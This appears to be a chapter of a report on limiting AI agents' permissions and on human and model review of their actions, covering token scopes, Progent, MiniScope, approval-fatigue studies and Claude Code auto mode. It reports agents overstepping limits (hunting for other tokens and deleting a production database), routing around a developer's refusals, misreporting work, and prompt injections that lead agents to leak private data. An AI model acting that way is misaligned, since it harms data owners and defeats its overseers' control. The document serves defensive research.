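Developers can't always use a narrow token, because some GitHub functions still require a classic one. According to GitHub's documentation for companies that host it themselves, only classic tokens can write to a public repository that belongs neither to the user nor to an organization she has joined. An agent that contributes to a stranger's open-source project this way would need a token that may also give access to the developer's private code. GitHub says it will close such gaps over time. Until then, the developer could create a separate account that can reach only public projects.

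Even a narrow selection of tools is unsafe if a tool does more than its description says. MCP servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Most agent software treats any server a user installs as trusted. A real limit has to come from a credential without permission to delete files, or from an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it. Few people use even the simple protections available. For example, only about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's server.

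Permissions also accumulate, because when an MCP call needs more access, the agent's software should request the new scopes together with all those it requested earlier. After a summary, a build repair and a task in a different part of the service, the token may cover all three jobs. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* shows why the designers chose this rule. The company's server asked only for the scope that each call required, and a client that didn't keep its earlier scopes got stuck in an endless loop. Such a client could gain permission to write but lose permission to read, then have to request reading again at the next step. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post lists a clarification of the rule among the changes in the July version.

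If a server doesn't specify which scopes a call needs, Claude requests all the scopes the server advertises, and Anthropic warns developers that this can make the consent prompt too broad. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes an agent that tries to delete a production database using a token with administrator rights that a user granted three hours earlier. The call goes through because the token is still valid, and MCP has no standard way for the server to request fresh confirmation.

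Agents can accumulate permissions as companies give them new tasks. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading and later wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team grants wider access than it intended instead of designing a new role, and rarely reviews the decision.

Narrow credentials can also stop useful work. The agent with the read-only token can explain why the build is failing but can't repair it, and the developer may respond by giving it the classic token to avoid the problem in future. Microsoft warns about teams that grant owner or administrator roles to get a pilot project moving and never reduce them. The agent may also look for a way around the restriction, as the one at PocketOS did. The developer therefore needs to keep stronger tokens out of the agent's workspace and have a quick way to grant it write access to one repository for as long as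 the repair takes.

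## Permissions worked out for each task

The coding assistant's read-only token doesn't let it repair the build, while its classic token gives it far more access than it needs to summarize issues. Any fixed set of permissions that covers several jobs has this problem, because it must include everything that any of the jobs needs. Suppose the shop's agent handles ten kinds of task, and each needs two permissions of its own plus one that all ten share. A fixed set for all of them contains 21 permissions, but each task uses only three. The agent doesn't need the other 18 to help a customer, but it could misuse any of them if it followed a hidden instruction in her message.

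Companies accept this excess with human staff. They assign permissions by role because changing an employee's access before every task would take too much time and coordination. An agent's task, however, usually arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions before the agent starts.

### Three checks that must agree

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests such a system for a company that uses agents in several departments. An agent receives a permission only if three checks all allow it:

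- The role ceiling is a fixed list of everything that agents in one department may ever hold.
- The task classifier is a model that reads the description of the task and predicts which permissions it needs.
- The forbidden combinations are rules that remove one of two permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading the database and sending web requests, unless company policy gives that department a reason to have both.

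The classifier assigns each permission a confidence between 0 and 1 that the task needs it, and riskier permissions require higher confidence. Noyan recommends thresholds of 0.8 for the riskiest group, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the safest. Reading the database is in the riskiest group, so if the classifier's confidence is 0.7, the agent starts without that permission.

The experiment used 600 invented requests to agents at an invented company with six departments. Each request was labeled with the fewest permissions, out of 15, needed to complete it. An AI model generated the requests and labels from the company's written policy. Noyan reports in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that agreement with the labels was almost perfect in a human review of 60 requests, but it was measured after disagreements had been settled. The classifier was trained on 500 of the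 requests and tested on the other 100.

To measure exposure, Noyan gives each permission 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk. There are four permissions in the riskiest group, eight in the middle and three in the safest, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

The table shows how much of this each arrangement removed, on average, from the 100 test requests.

| Checks in use | Points removed, out of 31 | Share removed |
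|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Task classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% |
| All three | 26.15 | 84.4% |

The classifier accounts for almost all of the reduction in exposure. Comparing it with an agent that has all 15 permissions slightly overstates its benefit, since many companies already limit access by role. But even for an agent that starts with only its department's permissions, the classifier removes 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

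A larger problem with the measure is that it also counts permissions the task needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The ceiling's extra 0.2 percentage points came from two requests where it removed a permission the task required, so the higher score reflects two more obstructed tasks rather than greater safety.

With the recommended thresholds, the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission on 21% of the requests, and adding the ceiling raised this to 23%. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that practical use would require this rate to be below 10% and precision to be at least 0.90, where precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needs, averaged over the 15 permissions. No setting met both conditions.

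The rules against combining certain permissions added nothing because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. They matter more if an attacker gets around the classifier and the agent receives every permission its department's ceiling allows. In that case, the rules removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the exposure in three departments and none in the other three. But they also blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in the data department. All but one of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, but the ceiling contained both, and the rule had already removed the one the task needed. Noyan suggests applying the rules only when an agent that has used one of the permissions tries to use the other, but hasn't tested this.

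### Safety against usefulness

Noyan compared two classifiers. The first, RoBERTa-large, is an encoder, a model that scores text but doesn't write any. It is small enough for a company to run itself, and training it on the 500 requests took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor. The second, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a general-purpose model from Anthropic that received a description of the permissions and six examples. Residual risk in the table is the average number of points from permissions that an agent received but didn't need.

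| Thresholds, riskiest to safest | Encoder: residual risk | Encoder: tasks denied something | Haiku: residual risk | Haiku: tasks denied something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 1.26 | 11% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 2.88 | 10% |

With each classifier, lower thresholds let more tasks finish but leave the agent with more permissions it doesn't need. The encoder is better for a company that wants little residual risk, but it never blocked fewer than 16% of tasks, so Haiku is better for a company that can't tolerate many blocked tasks.

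A company could use the third row, which Noyan uses for the main comparison, to choose between the encoder and Haiku. The encoder leaves 0.49 fewer points of risk per task than Haiku but obstructs ten more tasks in every hundred. If an employee needs five minutes to sort out an obstructed task, the encoder adds half a minute of staff time per task on average. It is worth using if the company would spend more than about a minute of staff time to remove one point of risk. This break-even point is rough because the difference of ten percentage points comes from only 100 requests.

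A better classifier might not improve these results much. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the encoder's unnecessary grants, partly because the same permission covers both harmless and confidential tables. Noyan calculated that using a fixed list of approved addresses instead of the classifier to decide on external email would raise precision and reduce the share of obstructed tasks from 21% to 18%. Noyan concludes that dividing coarse permissions into finer ones would now help more than a more capable model.

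These results come from one author and one synthetic company. Noyan trained and tested the encoder on the same six departments, so it may have partly memorized what each department usually needs. Every request was legitimate, so the 84.4% is the share of permissions removed, weighted by risk, not the share of attacks stopped. The classifier reads the task description and will grant too much if an attacker inserts text there.

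*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports a small test of how often attacks succeed when an agent has broad permissions and when it has permissions the researchers set for each task. The test used selected tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which CaMeL was tested. Attacks succeeded more often with broad permissions, by 58.3 percentage points when both versions shared the same run until the permissions made a difference, and by 33.3 points when they ran separately. These estimates are very uncertain, with intervals of 25 to 92 points and 8 to 67 points, and the only model tested was a small one that failed some tasks even without an attack. In an earlier pilot, an agent with permissions limited to the task made a legitimate payment twice. A shop's agent could likewise issue a refund twice, because permission for an operation doesn't ensure that the agent performs it only once.

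### Changing the permissions during the task

A task description doesn't always reveal which tools the task needs, so CaMeL has trouble with requests such as carrying out the to-do list in an email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead lets an AI model write a policy for the task and revise it as the agent learns more. The policy names the permitted tools and can restrict their arguments, for instance by allowing messages to only one recipient. A conventional program checks every tool call and blocks any that the policy doesn't allow.

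In their example, the policy changes as follows:

| What the agent has learned | Proposed policy | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants the list in a certain email carried out | Search for that email | Starts with this policy |
| The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Also read recent emails, look up the user's Slack name and post to Slack | Requires approval |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Post only to "alice" | Accepts automatically |
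| One of the emails contains an order to forward the inbox to a stranger | Also send email, if the order deceives the model | Requires approval |

The distinction between the second and third changes doesn't depend on a model's judgment. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed replacement, the change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

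The new policy must not allow any call the old one forbade. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true together, looks for a call that would break this rule. An injected instruction may deceive the model that writes the policy, but it can't widen the agent's permissions unless someone or something approves the change.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the policy changes required approval.

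These headline results show that a model can write policies that block most attacks. They don't test the approval rule, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Without any revisions, the first policy reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. The agent in these tests used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to deceive. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the absolute gain was much smaller.

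On ASB, most of the attacks that got past Progent used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools needed for the task. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

### The smallest set of scopes for a plan

A system can also calculate permissions from the agent's plan. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this for services that use OAuth. The agent submits the calls it plans to make, and MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that covers them. It asks the user to grant any scope the agent doesn't already have, then checks each call as the agent makes it.

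Picking the narrowest scope for each call can give the wrong answer. Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope covers only the first and opens three operations, another covers only the second and opens four different ones, and a third covers both and opens five. Picking the narrowest scope for each call opens seven operations, but the third scope alone opens five. Such choices are common in practice, since more than one scope covers 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. MiniScope therefore solves

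minimize Σ cost(v) · xᵥ, with every planned call covered

Here xᵥ is 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that scope v allows.

Zhu and colleagues compared these sets with the ones AI models chose when given the same plan and list of scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the best set 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations than necessary, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's allowed 47% more. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the running time. When the plan is known, arithmetic is evidently a better way to pick its scopes than a language model.

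The researchers also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only read-only functions, for which 32 operations would have been enough, but it requested scopes that allowed 50, including changing and deleting email. These findings are from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

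MiniScope can't set limits finer than the service's own scopes. If the user has granted permission to send email, an injected instruction can still change the recipient. A Progent policy could prevent that. The test requests were also synthetic. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the simulated user had to confirm permissions for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious that user was.

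There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost formula to choose between sets when neither contains the other, but does not examine whether the result is unique. Counting operations gives reading a public calendar the same weight as deleting one. A company that gave deletion more weight might get a different set for the same plan. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by letting developers replace the formula.

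### The plan determines the permissions

MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given, so it can grant broader permissions than the task requires if the plan is needlessly intrusive. For example, the shop's agent could find a duplicate charge by looking up one customer's order or by exporting all of last month's payments and searching the file. Even the smallest set of permissions for the second plan includes access to every customer's payments.

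Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. They write Π for the plans that would reach the goal g with at least quality q, A(π) for the permissions that plan π needs, and G for those the agent already has. The agent should first look for a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

If there is no such plan, and only then, the agent should ask for more access, offer a more modest result or ask the user what she wants. If several plans qualify, it should also weigh each plan's access, disclosure, cost and demands on the user's effort. These can conflict. One plan may read sensitive files locally while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company, and the owner then has to decide which she minds less.

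The agent may need some access just to discover which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest first giving it limited permission to look around, then having it separately request whatever the chosen plan needs. This reduces the agent's access while it explores, but exploring can itself expose it to hidden instructions.

Models could also learn to prefer less powerful tools. Yang and colleagues measured how often agents pick needlessly powerful tools and found that additional training significantly reduced how often they did so. They tested this only in simulations, and real plans differ in more than which of several interchangeable tools they use.

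### A price for extra access

Elastic least privilege, a proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, would give the agent a budget for permissions and show it, while it is still planning, how much of that budget each permission would use. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions that use no budget. It may request more within limits its owner has set, but a ceiling rules out dangerous combinations, however much budget the agent is willing to use. Each extra permission expires, and holding it uses up budget, which refills over time. The agent can return a permission early to save budget. If the budget runs out, the system withdraws everything above the baseline.

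The cost starts from the weights that set the length of each lease, which are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent's authority above its baseline is the sum of the weights of its extra permissions:

e = Σ w(x)

An agent with one extra permission to read and one to write has e = 1 + 3 = 4.

A multiplier makes the same permissions more expensive as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. Under Meta's Rule of Two, that combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that leads outside or changes something. If φ is the fraction of these three properties that the session has acquired, the multiplier is

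s = 1 / (1 − φ)

It is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. The third property would make it infinite, and the system refuses the request before calculating any price.

Repeated requests also raise the price. Each permission g has a hardening factor h, which depends on how recently the agent made its earlier requests:

h = 1 + λ Σ 2^(−a/T)

In this formula, a is the age of an earlier request in minutes, and the sum covers all earlier requests, including refused ones. Parkinson and colleagues set λ to 0.25 and T to 30 in their example. A request made just before therefore adds 0.25 to the factor, and one made half an hour earlier adds 0.125. The full cost per minute is

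ρ = s × Σ h × w(x)

Their worked example is the repair of a failing build in a public repository. The agent's baseline lets it read public issues, which are untrusted input, so the multiplier starts at 1.5. The cost then develops as follows:

| Minutes | Extra permissions | Calculation | Cost per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read the code | 1.5 × 1 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write the code | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) | About 14 | About 84 |

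Write access to a public repository is an outward channel, which raises the multiplier to 3, and the request six minutes earlier raises the hardening factor for writing to 1.22. The repair uses 93 units of budget. If the agent had requested both permissions at once for 20 minutes, it would have used 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute, and 240 in total. The 93-unit plan also gives the agent write access for less time, so an agent trying to save budget would limit its own access.

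In a second example, an issue in another public repository contains instructions to collect and publish the user's private code. The agent obeys and requests read access to one private repository per minute. It now has two of the three properties, and by the eighth repository the hardening factor has nearly tripled, so the total drawn from the budget has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so it can't support a ninth repository. The system combines the ninth request and the next 21 into one question to the owner, who sees that an agent meant to summarize issues is asking for 22 private repositories. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight.

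The ceiling, and not the price, prevents the theft in this example. The agent twice asks to open a pull request, which would have published the code, and the system refuses both times because the session has already combined untrusted input with private data. The second refusal comes after the agent has lost access to the private repositories, since the properties stay with the session. The budget limits only how much access the agent holds and for how long. With a full budget and no help from the owner, e could average at most 15 over an hour, because

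(600 + 5 × 60) / 60 = 15

The limit still allows five simultaneous write permissions, and an agent can do damage with one in seconds. It covers only access that the system itself granted, so it would not have counted the forgotten token at PocketOS, for example. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

Elastic least privilege is a proposal without an evaluation. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples as illustrations, and their results come from a short simulation. Nobody has shown that agents would choose better plans because of the prices, or that owners could set a budget that stops attackers without constantly interrupting useful work.

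The test of privilege labels by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues covered part of the idea because the tool descriptions included a cost as well as a privilege level. The labels somewhat reduced the use of powerful tools, but an agent faced no penalty for ignoring the costs. Under the full proposal, that agent would run out of budget and lose its extra access.

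## Human approval before each action

Progent, MiniScope and elastic least privilege all ask a person when an agent needs more access than it has. Many commercial agents ask much more often. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five of them in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that gave them little insight or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. A prompt protects users only if they can tell a bad action from a good one and are still paying attention when a bad one comes up.

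### What the reviewer sees

An agent can present its work for approval in several forms:

| What the agent shows | Example from the shop | What the reviewer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A command or tool call | Refund $80 on a numbered payment | Whose payment it is and whether it was a duplicate |
| A difference between two versions | The old and new wording of the returns policy | What else depends on the wording |
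| A draft | An unsent reply with an unissued refund | Whether the facts in it are true |
| A plan | Find last month's duplicate charges, refund them, write to the customers | Whether the agent will keep to it |

Commands are especially hard to judge because they don't show what will happen when the agent runs them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain enough, with some reports in both groups.

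Even a clear approval request can leave out information the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. To know she should refuse, the user has to remember that she limited the auditor to totals and know that the file contains raw rows, but an ordinary approval prompt shows her neither.

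*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a reviewer needs an independent basis for her judgment and the power to stop the action before it takes effect. If an employee's only evidence of a duplicate charge is the agent's claim that there was one, her approval adds very little.

Refusing one action may also fail to stop what the reviewer objects to. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it still respected his refusals. The researchers suggest giving reviewers separate options to refuse a single action, such as opening a password file, and to rule out any approach that needs the password.

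### Why attention fades

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said that three hours before a deadline he wouldn't read anything and would just test the result before shipping it.

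Approving requests without reading them usually has no bad consequences. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a person who approves everything is right 999 times, and she may not learn about the one mistake until much later. Reading each request takes up her time immediately.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost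 anything without approval.

An approval given out of fatigue is also a poor guide to what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a system that does this could learn to allow actions that nobody has read.

### One dangerous command per session

In a controlled study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command among ordinary ones. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were being evaluated in a coding study, not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that automatically reviews commands in Claude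 Code.

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic published both totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

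A rule that stopped a command if either the tester or the classifier objected would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so they were a poor backup for it.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. The classifier's rate stayed the same, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize.

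With this many testers, chance could easily have moved the 13.6% by about two percentage points, but not by much more. A larger concern is that the figure may not apply to other people and other work. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made automated review the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no stake in the project, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files are at risk. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a person who misses one would miss the next. A reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the study.

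The result is still strong evidence that people can overlook an obvious danger among routine requests, and the decline during sessions matches what developers told Salerno and colleagues. The result is much weaker evidence about an engineer who reviews one planned change to a live database. For such high-stakes changes, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

### Three designs for everyday users

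Yan tested approval with people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 Americans supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Each participant used one of three designs:

- Under per-action approval, the participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
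- Under automated review, a model allowed eight actions and asked the participant about the other ten.
- Under rules written in advance, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
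| Automated review | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group later, but the results were similar without them. Participants completed most of the necessary actions under every design, and those with the weakest protection felt as much in control as the others.

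The rules did little because most of them left the decision until an action came up. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Under the "ask" rules, participants were asked about 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreach action without blocking any necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

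Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Under per-action approval, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many people would be glad of it. But participants in the rules group also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that matched something they had said the assistant should never do. The study doesn't explain why they changed their minds, or why people who wrote rules approved more of the requests they saw.

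The two studies tested people under very different conditions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether people or models are better reviewers. People blocked 59.6% of the overreach in Yan's study but only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. Yan's participants had nothing to do but judge 18 requests in plain language, and more than a third of those were overreach. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding job when a single dangerous command appeared among the routine ones. The two results don't show how much each of these differences mattered.

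The model also had a different role in each study. In Anthropic's comparison, the classifier's verdict counted as the final decision. In Yan's, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, but participants made the final decision and approved 46% of them. If the model had refused everything it was unsure about, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. A model can be good at spotting questionable actions and still add little protection if a person makes every final decision.

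### Describing the consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen helps. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
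| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last of these screens quotes the user's restriction, then shows that the agent made the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user judges whether this breaks the restriction. The facts come from a separate program that records the agent's tool calls, so a misled agent can't describe its own actions as harmless. The user can also open the records behind each statement.

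Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the missing information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points could be due to chance (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers let through 7 of 30 on each of the two screens that showed the full history. The summary can also cause errors, because a reviewer may trust a confident statement that is wrong.

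Real reviewers would probably do worse than the volunteers, for whom an average of half the requests were forbidden. They would also need much more patience, since a developer who received 200 prompts a day and took 33 seconds on each would spend almost two hours a day reviewing them.

For the shop, a useful prompt might read: "Return $80 to the customer's card. The payment company shows two identical charges for this order. You can't recall the money." Many developers already consider whether they can undo an action, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show this. Deleting a file matters little if a copy exists, and the prompt can show whether one does.

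*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how 303 people responded to deception through an agent, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort. One weakness it identifies is that people concentrate on finishing the task and overlook signs of trouble. An interruption can break that concentration, but people get used to it if it comes every ten seconds.

### Fewer and larger decisions

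Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, and users can compare it with what they wanted. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans and form opinions about them. It doesn't measure how well they detect danger, since a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach.

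Mistakes are also cheaper to correct at this stage. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that it completes n steps without a mistake is

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 87.5% of the time will complete eight steps without an error only 34% of the time. If nobody checks its work until the end, an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

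Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, used such probabilities to choose a few points at which a person should check an agent's progress. They compared these checkpoints with a single check at the end in an experiment where 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The checkpoints reduced average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check took 38% less time because people had to review only the latest steps. The checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

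These results support early review but provide little evidence about safety, because almost every trial contained an error and the agent could always redo the faulty steps. A check after a payment or deletion comes too late, so the agent has to stop for one before such a step, even if none is scheduled.

A shop can also let an employee approve several actions at once. Suppose the agent flags 40 charges of $80 as duplicates and lists them together, showing both payments for each customer. The employee can compare the entries and notice one where the payments are a month apart, which she might miss in a series of 40 prompts. But one careless click could refund $3,200, so the shop still needs a limit on the total.

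Approving a plan doesn't make the agent follow it, so a separate program still has to check each tool call against the plan. People may also trust a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested whether people who took part in planning trusted more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that involvement in planning did not lead to appropriate trust.

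### Reviewing finished work

A pull request lets a developer approve or reject hours of an agent's work at once, because it shows every changed line, often with the results of automatic tests. According to Anthropic, Adobe's merchandising team has an agent build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers review the finished pull requests. The equivalent in the shop is a draft reply with a refund attached, which an employee can correct before anything reaches the customer.

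Larger decisions help only if reviewers have time for them. Otherwise this kind of review can also become superficial, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where reviewers couldn't keep up. Salerno and colleagues cite research finding that pull requests written partly by AI get fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone, and that developers merge them faster.

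A plausible account of how the agent did the work can also mislead reviewers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed 12 employees of a large technology company using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two.

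The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test with another 12 people, it helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The groups were small, but the results suggest that users' speed and confidence are poor measures of how well a display works.

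Some harm never appears in the finished work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents while they run. An agent could write faultless code but send a customer list to an outside server along the way, and the pull request wouldn't show it. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database before it had any finished work to submit. Review at the end is therefore safe only if the agent works on a copy, without credentials for the live system or a way to send out confidential data. Any exception needs its own approval immediately before the agent acts.

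The shop's employee has an easier job than the developer because one reply and one refund contain few facts to check. If the screen shows the draft beside the two $80 charges, pulled directly from the payment company's records, she can check the refund in seconds without relying on what the agent says happened.

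## Automated review by another model

An employee can check one refund in seconds, but few people will read all of the several hundred commands a coding agent may run in an afternoon. A separate model can review them instead. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic released it as a preview for Team plan customers on March 24, 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and all users got access in July.

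### How auto mode decides

Auto mode applies fixed rules before it consults a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes an action can take:

- Rules written by the user, and a built-in list of tools that can't change anything, settle some actions immediately. Auto mode sets aside user rules that are so broad that they would let the agent run almost any program.
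- Edits to files in the project folder go ahead without review, because a developer can inspect them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before giving a final verdict. Most actions pass the quick stage, so few have to wait for the slower one.

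The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as web page text, because they may contain hidden instructions. A separate program scans those results for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Given only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

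Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the code) doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. The classifier is also supposed to block an agent that hits a login error and starts searching settings files for other tokens, which is how the deletion at PocketOS began.

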